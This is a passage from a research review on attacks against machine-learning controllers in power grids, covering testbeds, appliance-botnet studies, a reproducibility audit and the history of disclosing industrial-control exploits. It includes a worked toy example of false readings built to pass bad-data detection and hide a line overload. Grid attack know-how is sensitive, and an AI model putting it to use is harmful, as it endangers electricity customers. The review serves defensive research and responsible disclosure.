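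A failure would also need careful interpretation, because the test could reject a controller that would be safe behind a good detector. The altered readings bypass bad-data detection, as they did in the Berkeley Lab tests. A developer could fairly respond by testing the controller and detector together. Article 15 permits this, since the duty applies to the whole system and allows backup measures.

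For electricity, the developer would normally decide whether the controller has passed. Under the Act's original text, providers of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an independent body. The developer would choose the scenarios, the size of the disturbances and, unless a standard fixes them, the thresholds. An outside researcher could check the result only with access to the controller, the grid data and the perturbation agents.

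## Testbeds that add communications, devices and grid protection

The learned controllers in the earlier experiments failed in simulators that do little more than calculate power flows. A power flow calculation shows where a grid settles after a change. It leaves out the seconds in between, when the frequency swings and relays start disconnecting equipment or customers because readings have gone out of range. A failure in such a simulator might never happen on a real grid, because relays would contain it. A real grid might also break apart before it reaches the healthy settled state that the simulator shows.

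A run can also be hard to interpret when the solver finds no solution to the power flow equations. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) treats this as a sign of voltage collapse, which forces the operator to cut off some customers. That is often right, but solvers also fail for numerical reasons, and a missing solution doesn't show how many customers would lose power.

### The feasibility gap

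The feasibility gap is how much harder it is to harm a grid than to fool a controller in software. An attack on measurements must get past detectors and obey physical laws, and Zhang and colleagues set out two further conditions. The attacker must compute the altered readings in time to use them, and the controller's resulting mistake must harm the grid.

The toy grid shows how physical laws limit the attacker's choices. Its lines have equal reactance, so the flows on AB and BC must add up to the flow on AC. With 30 MW of demand at B and 90 MW at C, the flows are 50 MW on AB, 20 MW on BC and 70 MW on AC, which puts AB over its 45 MW limit. Suppose an attacker can change each reading by up to 6 MW and wants to hide the overload.

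| Reading (MW) | True | Only AB altered | Projected | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 50 | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| BC | 20 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| AC | 70 | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| AB + BC = AC? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overload hidden? | – | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing AB alone hides the overload but fails the bad-data check. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues review handle this by projection, which replaces the attack with the nearest consistent set of changes. Here the projected attack passes the check but no longer hides the overload. An attacker who searches among consistent changes from the start can succeed, but has to alter three meters instead of one. If the power station and town B also have meters, those would each need to change by 9 MW, and no consistent set of changes within 6 MW hides the overload.

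Real models show a similar but less regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which physical limits and bad-data detection made a learned model for security assessment harder to fool. In another, requiring generation to match demand affected how far inputs could safely vary at some operating points, but it made no difference once the researchers also limited generation and load. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured for each controller.

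The attacker also has limited time and knowledge. Each added constraint makes the altered readings harder to compute, and at some operating points no solution exists. The attacker may not know which readings the controller uses, since they come from meters spread over a wide area and their description can be confidential. An experiment that gives the attacker a complete list of inputs leaves out the work of finding them.

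### The exchange over appliance botnets

Even a feasible attack may do little damage if protection equipment absorbs it. The clearest example, which involves no learned controller, is an exchange about botnets made up of large numbers of hijacked, internet-connected appliances that use a lot of power. These attacks change real demand, so all the readings are true and bad-data detection is irrelevant.

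Soltan and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls many air conditioners, water heaters or similar appliances in the right area and can switch them at the same time. The attacker needs no information about how the grid operates. They study line overloads and frequency in separate simulations.

Frequency falls when demand suddenly exceeds generation, and generators disconnect if it falls too far. In a small model of the western US grid, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. Soltan and colleagues estimate that this jump would take about 90,000 air conditioners. At their figure of 1 kilowatt each, that is 90 MW, so total demand in the model must be only about 300 MW. They put the US winter peak at about 500,000 MW, and a 30% increase on that would take 150 million air conditioners. The percentage is therefore more meaningful than the number of air conditioners, which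 depends on the model's small size.

The Polish result is more worrying because the model is much larger. In the model, which used data for the 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load. The attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households. Soltan and colleagues also found that a 5% rise in demand at peak hours could increase generation costs by 20% without causing any failures.

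Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the analysis with more of the grid's own defences. They modelled four kinds of protection:

- Generators disconnect when the frequency is too high or too low.
- Before it falls that far, relays cut off preselected blocks of customers, which is called under-frequency load shedding.
- Overloaded lines disconnect after a delay that shortens as the overload grows.
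- Voltage relays also act after a delay.

Load shedding probably matters most. Suppose demand jumps from 100 to 130 MW and the generators can supply at most 110 MW. Without load shedding, the frequency falls until the generators disconnect and everyone loses power. With it, relays disconnect customers using 20 MW, and the generators supply the remaining 110 MW.

Huang and colleagues also linked the two kinds of simulation. For each event, their program first simulates the swings in frequency. If the grid reaches a stable state, the program uses that state as the starting point for a full alternating-current power flow, then works out which relays would act and when. They rejected the linear approximation for this purpose because it is valid only when voltages are near their normal values.

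| | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Small western US model for frequency; Polish model with 3,120 buses for line failures | North American regional system with over 5,000 buses |
| Frequency and line flows | Simulated separately | Simulated together |
| Load shedding at low frequency | No | Yes |
| Delays before relays act | No | Yes |
| Worst result | Loss of all generators, or of 86% of load | Split into islands, or controlled load shedding |

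When Huang and colleagues applied the attack conditions from the earlier work to their system, there was no blackout. They then designed stronger attacks. The most powerful, with more than 8 million air conditioners under the attacker's control, could split the grid into three or more separately running islands or trigger load shedding. They concluded that blacking out the whole system, or even a large part of it, would be very difficult. For comparison, the Mirai botnet of 2016 had about 600,000 devices, most of them far too small to affect a grid.

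The added protections are a good explanation for the difference, but the two studies also used different grids, and a grid with more spare capacity would do better under either method. Huang and colleagues partly address this by running their program on a simplified model from earlier work, where a power flow calculation alone indicates a blackout but the combined simulation shows load shedding preventing it. Adding the same protections to the Polish model would test the most alarming result more directly.

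The attack still does harm even without a blackout. Load shedding leaves some customers without electricity, and each island is more vulnerable to the next fault. Adding detail to the simulation made one outcome less severe, but it also revealed the split into islands, which had not appeared in the earlier simulations.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) continued the exchange by re-examining the assumption that existing protections are enough. It reports that an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state can launch more sophisticated attacks. The protections may be adequate against the uninformed attacker of 2018 but not against this one, which makes keeping grid data confidential more important.

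Defences also cost money. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, presents algorithms that choose generator settings so that no line is overloaded immediately after an attack. Route Fifty (2019) reports that one such algorithm, tested on a 39-bus model of New England, made the grid robust to a 9% rise in demand but might raise costs by about 6%. Whether the defence is worth that cost depends on how likely an attack is. In August 2019, the US Government Accountability Office cited a National Renewable Energy Laboratory official who thought the likelihood was low but could increase.

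A learned controller's survival time in Grid2Op likewise can't be used to estimate how much of a real grid would lose power. Grid2Op ends an episode when any customer loses power, so it would count successful load shedding as a total failure.

### Four testbeds that model more of the grid

Co-simulation runs a grid simulator and a communications simulator together so that each affects the other. For example, a delayed message can postpone a control action, and a power failure can stop equipment from sending measurements. In *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, Bader, Sen and colleagues surveyed 36 publications on the effects of grid attacks and found only one that considered both the grid and its communications.

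A testbed can simulate the communications network by calculating how messages would travel, or emulate it by running real network software on virtual machines. In a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, some devices are physical and exchange signals with the simulated grid.

| Testbed | Grid model | Communications | Real hardware | What is open | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATI[P]G | Distribution grid with changing frequency | Simulated | None | Public release planned in 2023 | Not demonstrated |
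| RESLab | Large synthetic transmission grid with changing frequency | Emulated | One automation controller | Several components; the grid simulator is commercial | Not demonstrated |
| Wattson | Distribution grid, settled states only | Emulated | None, but checked against a physical testbed | Testbed and recorded data, without the attack library | Not demonstrated |
| palaestrAI with MIDAS | Distribution grid, settled states only | None in the 2022 experiment | None | Code and experiment definitions | Yes |

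#### NATI[P]G

Bel, Kim and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wanted a testbed that researchers could use without special hardware. In *Co-Simulation Framework For Network Attack Generation and Monitoring*, they combined three existing programs in one container, a package that includes everything needed to run them. GridLAB-D simulates the grid, NS-3 simulates the network, and HELICS passes data between the two and synchronises their clocks.

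The example grid is a standard 123-bus distribution network split into three microgrids, small areas that can run on their own generation. A control centre requests measurements from each microgrid's substation every four seconds and can send it commands. Some simulated relays react to high current or abnormal frequency. An attacker between the control centre and a substation can alter messages in either direction.

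The experiments included false commands to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. A grid-following inverter takes its voltage and frequency from the network, while a grid-forming inverter sets its own. After the commands, the grid-forming inverter quickly restored its output voltage, but the grid-following inverter's output kept varying with the commands. A testbed that shows only the settled state would not show that recovery.

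Another result shows that a more detailed simulation isn't necessarily more believable. When the attacker separated the microgrids, the frequency in one of them rose to around 71 hertz, against a normal US value of 60. Bel and colleagues attribute that microgrid's difficulties to limited generation, but a shortage of generation would normally make the frequency fall. The rise could be due to load shedding that cut off too many customers, or to a problem in the model. In either case, protection on a real generator would probably disconnect it well before the frequency reached 71 hertz. The testbed is useful for comparing cases, but this figure shouldn't be read as a prediction.

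A learned controller could presumably take over the control centre's job of reading measurements and sending commands. Bel and colleagues list neural networks among their future plans, but for routing messages through the network rather than for this job.

#### RESLab

*Design and Evaluation of A Cyber-Physical Resilient Power System Testbed* (Sahu, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2020) describes RESLab, a testbed at Texas A&M University that reproduces more of a utility's equipment. RESLab simulates a large synthetic grid laid out over the area of Texas, along with a communications network designed to match it. Its grid simulator, a commercial product from the same family that Huang and colleagues used, models how the grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance.

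The testbed's only physical grid device is an automation controller of the kind utilities install to collect measurements and issue commands. Real devices respond in ways that a simplified model may omit, but they are expensive and often use manufacturers' own protocols. Sahu and colleagues therefore emulate nearly everything else on virtual machines, which also makes the testbed easier to move to another laboratory than one built around specialised hardware.

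RESLab also has a software version of its control centre, written in Python, that reads measurements and sends commands. Most reinforcement-learning tools use Python too, so this would be a convenient place to connect a learned controller. However, the paper is about detecting intrusions and doesn't test one.

#### Wattson

Bader and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that their testbed, Wattson, behaves like real equipment. They simulated a physical low-voltage network in Wattson and ran the same attack on both. Over 20 simulated runs, power, voltage and current closely matched the laboratory measurements, and message timings varied by a median of only 56 milliseconds.

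The one visible difference was an extra dip of about 4 kilowatts in the laboratory measurements each time the attacker reduced an inverter's output. Bader and colleagues suggest that the inverter overreacted or that there was a small measurement error. Wattson could not reproduce an overreaction because it calculates only settled states. The comparison also covered just three inverters and three loads, so it supports the model's accuracy on ordinary events more than its accuracy in a large cascade.

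The main experiments used a much larger distribution grid with 475 electrical components and 239 network nodes. In one of them, a flood of messages cut off 51 of the 119 stations that report measurements. The grid kept running, but the control centre's estimate of its state became badly inaccurate. A learned controller that relied on this estimate could make poor decisions even though no one had altered any readings.

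In another experiment, the attacker shut down two renewable plants and sent false readings that showed them still running. These readings conflicted with those from the rest of the grid, but state estimation didn't identify them as false. It wrongly estimated that an extra 2 MW of power was leaving the grid at a different location, where the readings were correct. Bader and colleagues warn that an operator might respond by cutting off customers there. Inconsistent readings can therefore show that something is wrong without showing where, and a control system that acts automatically on the estimate may make matters worse.

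Anyone can download Wattson, along with the network traffic and grid states recorded in the experiments. The team withheld the attack library because of ethical concerns and the risk of misuse. Users can replace the software on any simulated device, so they could run a learned controller in the control centre, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

#### palaestrAI with MIDAS

palaestrAI is the only one of the four designed around learning programs. Researchers at OFFIS, a computer-science institute in Oldenburg, Germany, use it to train programs that act in the same environment with conflicting goals. A companion package, MIDAS, supplies the simulated grid, weather and demand. In Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, the attacker is a learned program and the controllers it disturbs follow a fixed rule.

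The experiment uses a standard medium-voltage grid. The attacker controls generators at three buses and can see only local measurements. At six other buses, controllers adjust reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that mainly affects voltage:

new setting = old setting − D × (voltage − 1), kept within the inverter's range

A voltage of 1 is normal, and D determines how strongly the controller reacts. The controller is vulnerable because each correction responds to a voltage that may already have changed. If the attacker keeps reversing its output, the corrections can arrive at the wrong time and add to the disturbance.

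An earlier paper had worked out this attack for a grid without changing weather or demand. Veith and colleagues reproduced it, then added weather and consumption data, and finally replaced the fixed attacker with a learned one. The learned attacker found the same back-and-forth pattern without being told about it, and reversed its output more quickly than the fixed one. It was rewarded for pushing the voltages it could see away from normal, with no explicit reward for oscillation.

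Veith and colleagues say the learned attack is far more effective because the program learned how strongly the controllers react. But only the fixed attacker had to wait 25 steps between reversals, so some of the learned attacker's advantage may come from not having to wait. A fixed attacker with a shorter waiting time would be a fair comparison.

The attacker also has very large resources for a grid of this size. Each solar plant has a capacity of 50 megavolt-amperes, about 78 times the constant load at a single bus. Veith and colleagues chose a high value so that the attack would show up within a short simulation. They acknowledge that the simulation omits inertia, which slows frequency changes on a real grid, and grid codes, the rules generators must follow. A real operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation, and they rate the threat to real systems as low.

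This candour and the published code and experiment definitions make the work more useful. Another team could add the grid codes, shrink the plants and test whether the attack still works. It could also replace the fixed-rule controllers with learned ones, which Veith and colleagues planned to do next.

### Speed, realism and confidential data

Learned controllers need many training steps, and detailed testbeds are slow. One of Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues' controllers needed about 1.5 million steps, which would take 14 years on a testbed that runs in real time if each step covers five minutes. Emulated networks have to run at roughly real speed because they use real network software. Wattson calculates only steady states, partly so that the grid simulation can keep up.

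The practical solution is to train controllers and adversaries in a fast simulator and then replay the most serious failures in a detailed one. Replaying a hundred hour-long failures would take about four days on one machine. Some would not recur because a relay acts in time or the false readings fail the bad-data check. Replay can miss failures that occur only in the detailed testbed, such as those caused by delayed messages, so the controller should also run there under ordinary conditions.

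Realism also depends on data that researchers often can't share. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has rules on critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), which is specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack. CEII includes the detailed power flow models that transmission companies file with FERC, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. It is exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law, but researchers can request it by explaining why they need it and signing a non-disclosure agreement.

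A researcher may therefore be able to test a controller on a real grid model without being allowed to publish the model. The results can also be sensitive, since a list of the lines whose loss causes the most damage is vulnerability information even if the paper omits the underlying data. These restrictions make realistic results harder to check. The Polish model that Soltan and colleagues used is available with MATPOWER, a free power flow package, but readers of a study of a real North American system may have to trust a grid model they can't examine.

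Synthetic grids avoid much of this problem. Their designers use public information, such as where people live and where power stations are, to invent a network that is statistically similar to real ones. The grid that RESLab uses covers Texas but doesn't reproduce the state's actual lines. Researchers can publish the whole model and the damage an attack causes without identifying a real line as critical.

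However, a synthetic grid may match real ones in ordinary operation and still behave differently in an emergency. Load shedding and relay delays were decisive in the exchange over appliance botnets, so a model with the right number of lines but invented relay settings could give the wrong answer. Synthetic grids are good for finding out whether a kind of attack can work at all, but much less reliable for estimating how many customers it would affect.

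Researchers with access to confidential grid data could run the same published code on that data and on a synthetic grid. Other teams could check the method on the synthetic grid, and the confidential run would show whether the result holds under real conditions. The paper could report the confidential result as a total, such as the share of demand lost, without naming any lines. Readers would have to trust that figure, but they could examine the code that produced it.

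## A reproducibility audit of 34 smart-grid attack papers

Most researchers who attack machine learning in power grids do not publish their code. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2024), Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany reviewed 34 papers on such attacks and tried to run whatever code they could get. Six papers supplied source code, and only one of the six packages worked without repairs. The three auditors had co-written that one themselves.

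### Selection and scoring

The papers date from 2019 to early 2024. Their targets include load forecasts, electricity-theft detectors and intrusion detectors, and only seven concern reinforcement learning. Sánchez and colleagues give no search terms or rules for including a paper, and they describe a systematic review as future work. Their sample leaves out the 2021 Berkeley Lab paper and *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, both of which attack learned controllers. Adding the Berkeley Lab paper, which gave an address for its code, would raise the share of papers with code only slightly, from 6 of 34 (18%) to 7 of 35 (20%).

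The auditors checked each paper on ten points. Five concern the written description:

- the target model
- its hyperparameters, which are settings such as network size that the designers choose before training
- the training procedure
- the availability of the data
- the split between training and test data

The other five concern the code. The auditors asked whether each paper came with source code, instructions and the attack itself, whether the code ran, and whether its results agreed with the paper's claims. Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed dataset, so for reinforcement-learning papers the auditors asked whether the simulated environment was available.

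Four of the 34 papers supplied attack code. Another 13 gave the attack only as pseudo-code, which outlines a program's steps but can't be run, and the remaining 17 gave neither. None of the seven reinforcement-learning papers supplied attack code, so none of the audited papers came with a package that would let another team repeat an attack on a learned grid controller.

### What happened when the auditors ran the code

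| Target of the attack | Attack code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | Yes | A data file was missing |
| Time-series regression | Yes | Program modules and instructions were missing |
| Power-quality recognition | Yes | Files were missing and a library import failed |
| Energy pricing | No | The data download failed |
| State estimation | Pseudo-code only | The target model ran after repairs |
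| Intrusion detection | Yes | The code ran and agreed with the paper's claims |

Most of these faults are mundane. The load-forecasting package, by Yize Chen of the Berkeley Lab work and two colleagues, called for a data file that was not in the repository. The time-series package lacked part of a copied software library and had no instructions for the order in which to run its programs. The power-quality package failed to import a function from Keras, a library for building neural networks. Library developers move and rename functions between versions, so code can stop working unless its authors record the versions they used.

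The state-estimation package had the same problem. The auditors had to modify code that relied on three different libraries before the target model would run. Even with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, their results differed slightly from the original ones. They had only pseudo-code for the attack, so they reran the target model but not the attack.

The energy-pricing package depended on data stored elsewhere, which the auditors could not retrieve. Well-made packages can fail this way too. FICS Research's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) describes an award-winning study of website cookies. When researchers tried to repeat it, 14.9% of the original web addresses no longer worked. Studies on synthetic grids can avoid this problem by including a copy of their data, which needs no outside updates.

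Because the intrusion-detection package worked, Sánchez and colleagues could use it for a new experiment. They ranked the detector's six inputs by influence and then altered every possible pair. Altering the two most influential inputs did the most damage. But the package came from the auditors' own paper, so their success is weak evidence that a stranger could have used it. The other 33 papers yielded five packages (15%), and none of the five ran as supplied.

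Some figures in the audit's text don't match its table, though the discrepancies don't change the conclusion. Sánchez and colleagues write that about 40% of the papers with code lacked instructions and that 40% lacked attack code, but the table shows two papers out of six, or 33%, in both cases. They may have left their own package out of these two calculations, since two out of five would be 40%. The text also names only 12 papers with pseudo-code, one of them twice, while the table marks 13.

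*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the audit's first author, reprints the table and the counts unchanged and labels the survey "prior to 2024". The figures therefore describe the field as it was about three years ago. Some more recent work on grid control reuses earlier attacks but does not always replicate them. Tjhay and colleagues, for example, changed both the objective and the target of the Berkeley Lab attack, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original numbers.

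### Asking the authors for code

Two of the 34 papers offered their materials on request. One set was again the auditors' own intrusion-detection package, which they obtained, ran and found to support the paper's claims. The other paper covered attacks on solar power forecasts, and its corresponding author was unable to supply the data. The audit's only independent request therefore failed, though a single request is very little evidence.

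Larger studies of computer security give a better idea of how requests turn out. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) were still waiting for access to about 1% of the papers they examined, in some cases after months. In a follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) obtained most of the packages they asked for. Two requests remained open, one because the contact's email address no longer existed.

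Access on request can evidently work, but it depends on someone staying reachable and keeping the files. Researchers change jobs and lose their university addresses, so an institution would stay reachable longer than an individual author. Public links can also fail. The 2025 study found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them from papers published in the previous four years.

### Is grid research worse than other security research?

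Sánchez and colleagues compare their 18% with the 2023 study, which looked at four leading security conferences and covered only papers that use machine learning. The 2025 study covered papers on all topics at four applied security conferences.

| | Grid attack papers | Machine learning, leading conferences | Applied conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 34 | 744 | 2,009 |
| Papers with a package | 18% | 40% | 29% |
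| Packages that ran without repairs | 1 of 6 | 28% | 22% |
| Papers with reproduced results | 1 of 34 | 8% | 3.9% |

The audit gives the leading conferences' share as 39%, as does the 2023 paper, but 298 of 744 is 40%. Sánchez and colleagues also write that 82% of the security packages needed repairs, but the 2023 paper reports that 28% worked immediately, which leaves 72%.

The grid papers seem to share code less often than papers at the leading conferences. If the 34 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 8% and 34%, which is below the leading conferences' 40% but includes the applied conferences' 29%. Different counting methods may also explain some of the gap. Olszewski and colleagues searched the web and authors' pages for code that a paper didn't link to, while Sánchez and colleagues don't describe a similar search.

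There is less reason to think the grid packages are of poorer quality. If each package had the 28% chance of working that the 2023 study found, all five would fail about 19% of the time (0.72⁵). The larger problem in grid research is that so few packages exist.

The shortage affects new attack research as well. In *GAN-GRID*, Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues (2024) wanted to attack models that predict whether a grid is becoming unstable, but they found no open code for any published model, so they built their own. They fooled these models in up to 99% of attempts, but without the code for the published models, nobody can check whether those are easier or harder to fool. Efatinasab and colleagues then released their models, attacks and dataset, so other teams can at least test attacks on the same models.

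Sánchez and colleagues describe a "noticeable resistance" to sharing code. Their evidence shows that the code is missing, but not that anyone refused to share it. In the 2023 study, 90% of the papers that withheld their data gave no reason. Some grid researchers may have safety concerns, and others may not have got round to preparing a release.

### The code that Pan and colleagues promised

Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against the L2RPN winners. Their paper, *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, says at the start of its experimental section that the code "will be made publicly available". The auditors gave the paper full marks on all five points of description but recorded both its source code and its attack code as missing. The code still seems to be unavailable, since web searches by title and author find no repository,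 although it could be on a page that doesn't mention the paper. In the 2023 study, about 1% of papers promised code for later or linked to an empty repository, sometimes years after publication.

A paper can get full marks for description without its experiment being repeatable. Pan and colleagues give the size of the adversary's neural network, its learning rate and the minimum time between attacks, but not the random seeds, library versions or list of lines the adversary could attack. On the larger grid it could attack about ten of the 59 lines, and there are roughly 63 billion ways to choose ten. Another team might guess that these were the ten lines the contest organisers used for their own opponent, but couldn't confirm it. If that team's adversary did less damage than the original, the cause could be the choice of lines, the training or an error in the published result.

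### What a usable release must contain

Olszewski and colleagues traced most of the failures in their 2023 study to five causes: unrecorded library versions, missing files, poor instructions, special hardware, and packages not designed to reproduce the paper's results. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its code only printed "DONE!". These causes and the audit's failures suggest that a package for a learned grid controller needs six parts.

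| Part | What to include | Use without the attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Exact versions of the simulator, power flow solver and learning libraries | Run the controller as its authors did |
| Seeds | The seeds for training, scenarios and attacks | Repeat the training and any random attacks |
| Scenarios | Grid model, demand and generation series, start times | Test under the same conditions |
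| Trained controller | Network parameters, input scaling and fixed rules | Test the same target |
| Attack settings | Attackable lines or readings, frequency and size limits | Build a new attack with the same limits |
| Expected outputs | Results for every scenario, with and without attacks | Check a repeated run or a rewritten attack |

The release also needs the exact commands to run, which someone outside the team should try first.

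Pinned versions matter because the simulator is still changing. Ecosyste.ms' *Grid2Op* entry lists an update on 7 October 2026. A list of versions is the minimum, but old versions can become hard to install. Olszewski and colleagues found packages from as late as 2022 that needed a version of TensorFlow the usual installer no longer offered. They recommend a container or a virtual machine, which keeps the old software together with the code.

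A seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't show that the result is typical, so researchers should report results for several seeds. A seed can also stop reproducing a run when software versions change, as happened with the state-estimation package. For line-disconnection attacks, a simple safeguard is to publish a list of the lines removed and when each was removed.

Releases often omit the trained controller, and only 17% of the packages in the 2023 study included a trained model. A release of the KAIST controller that Pan and colleagues attacked must include the averages and standard deviations from training as well as the network's parameters. The controller uses them to convert each reading to its distance from the average, in standard deviations, before passing it to the neural network. If the average flow on a line is 40 MW and the standard deviation is 10 MW, a flow of 50 MW enters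 the network as 1.0. With a standard deviation of 20 MW, it enters as 0.5, and the same network may choose a different action.

Expected outputs should include a range as well as an average. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. That threshold is too strict for much of the work on grid control. In two of the tests that Pan and colleagues ran on the larger grid, the original KAIST controller lasted 35 and 46 steps against an adversary trained on it. The second figure is 31% higher and would not count as a reproduction of the first, but with standard errors of 6 and 10 steps, the difference could easily be due to chance. Publishing the results for each scenario would let another team make this comparison properly.

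An independent check before publication can catch some faults. Some security conferences have committees that run authors' packages and award badges to those that work. At ACSAC, an applied security conference, over 90% of packages went through this check. When Olszewski and colleagues tried the conference's packages for the 2025 study, the checked ones were more likely to run, but only 40% of all the packages worked. Software keeps changing after the check, so a badge may soon be out of date if the package has no container.

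### Sharing everything except the attack code

Researchers can publish all six parts while withholding the attack code and the trained adversary. Some of this sharing already happens. L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions* lists seven downloadable controllers from past competitions. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* documents the settings of the simulator's standard random opponent, including its attack budget and the power lines it can remove on each grid. A paper that used this opponent could share its whole attack in a few lines of settings, because the opponent's code is already public.

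Such a release would let another team repeat the unattacked runs and the random disconnections in Pan and colleagues' experiments. With a list of the lines that the trained adversary removed, the team could also replay the adversary's attacks, but it would need a new adversary to run an adaptive attack.

The team could then use the expected outputs to check whether the new adversary was at least as strong as the original under the same limits. If it did as much damage, the team would have confirmed that the controller was vulnerable without seeing the original attack code. If it did less, the team couldn't tell whether the new adversary was badly trained or the original claim was exaggerated without the original code or trained adversary.

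## What followed earlier attack publications in industrial control

Researchers who publish attacks on industrial equipment usually hope to push manufacturers and owners into fixing it. Critics expect attackers to benefit first, and Bader and colleagues withheld Wattson's attack library for the same reason. Prominent publications go back to 2007, so there is now some evidence on both predictions.

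### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by attacking its control system. The US Department of Homeland Security ran the experiment, which it called Aurora, and gave CNN a video of it that September.

Far more came out in 2014, apparently by mistake. A member of the public had asked DHS for files on Operation Aurora, a series of foreign cyberattacks on Google and other companies. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, DHS instead sent a video clip and 840 pages on the generator test, also called Aurora. The department said that it had reviewed the documents thoroughly and had released them before. Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, called this "nonsense", according to The Fiscal Times' *U.S. Power Grid Imperiled by DHS Data Dump* (2015). The test's original project lead writes in Langner's *Aurora revisited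 by its original project lead* (2014) that the office handling the request seems to have confused the two Auroras, but he couldn't rule out a deliberate decision to publish.

People also disagreed about how much the documents revealed. Weiss thought DHS had released critical information. Peterson (2014), who founded the control-system security firm Digital Bond, found mostly weekly reports that repeated one another. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014) reported that DHS had been considerably more concerned in 2007 than it had let on.

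The publicity does not seem to have led to many repairs. Weiss wrote in Control Global's *Google Aurora vs ICS Aurora* (2014) that all but two utilities had done nothing about the problem, while DHS maintained that the industry had dealt with it. Weiss was a campaigner on the issue, and his figure doesn't come from a survey. But if he was roughly right, very few owners had acted after seven years of publicity and a dramatic video. No attacker has been confirmed to have destroyed a generator in this way, so the critics' fears have not come true either.

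### The 2009 paper on false data

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter published *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* in 2009. Its result explains why the toy grid's consistent false readings pass bad-data detection. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on standard synthetic grids of up to 300 buses, including cases where the attacker could reach only some meters.

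The core of the attack is one line of algebra, so withholding the code would have hidden almost nothing from a competent engineer. If the paper had not been published, operators would have gone on trusting a check that can fail. The paper named no product or real network, so it gave attackers no specific target.

Other researchers soon began working on defences. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) showed that an operator can detect every such attack by securing as many meters as there are unknowns, provided that those meters alone determine the grid's state. The toy grid has two unknowns, the voltage angles at B and C. The flows on AB and AC determine both angles, so if the meters on those two lines are secure, any false reading elsewhere will be inconsistent with theirs.

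Securing AB alone is not enough. With true demand of 30 MW at B and 90 MW at C, an attacker could leave the AB reading at 50 MW and change the other five to show 55 MW on AC, 5 MW on BC, demand of 45 MW at B and 60 MW at C, and a station output of 105 MW. These readings are consistent but understate C's demand by a third.

A real grid has hundreds or thousands of unknowns, so full protection is expensive. *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators* (Dán and Sandberg, 2010) therefore examined which meters to secure first on a limited budget. The open description of the attack allowed other researchers to work out its limits and remedies, as in the later exchange over appliance botnets. It is harder to tell how many control rooms have installed those remedies, and the many defensive papers don't show that any grid is safer.

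### Project Basecamp

Peterson's firm, Digital Bond, went much further in January 2012, when it released working attack code. Researchers from Digital Bond and the security company Rapid7 had examined six widely used programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. They presented the work, called Project Basecamp, at a conference in Miami. They also added an attack module for one controller to Metasploit, a free program that both security testers and attackers use to run known exploits, and planned more modules for other makes.

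Peterson explained his reasons in SecurityWeek's *Rapid7's Metasploit to get SCADA Exploits*. Such attacks had been difficult to demonstrate to a plant manager, and he hoped security staff with a working tool would press vendors to add basic protections. He wanted a "Firesheep moment", a reference to a 2010 program that made it easy to take over other people's web accounts on shared Wi-Fi. Large websites began encrypting their traffic more widely after its release.

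The US government objected through ICS-CERT, the DHS team for industrial incidents. Its alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* (2012), criticized the researchers for not coordinating with ICS-CERT or the vendors. It warned that the release made attacks more likely and that the modules could help less skilled users. It also noted that owners could find their own exposed devices with the same free search tools available to attackers.

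Bob Radvanovsky, a security consultant, agreed that vendors needed prodding but thought there were safer ways to alert equipment owners than publishing the equipment's weaknesses. He told Krebs on Security (2012) that installing a fix can be slow and costly, partly because regulated owners must follow a set procedure for any change. Some vendors had said they would fix the problems only in future hardware, so current owners had nothing to install. Radvanovsky and a partner had listed more than half a million control-system devices reachable from the internet. They took the list to DHS and left the department to contact the owners.

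Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, also worked with Digital Bond to turn some of Basecamp's findings into seven purely defensive checks. These let owners look for some of the most serious configuration errors the project had found. Owners could run the checks without using the attack modules, so at least part of the project's benefit didn't depend on releasing those modules.

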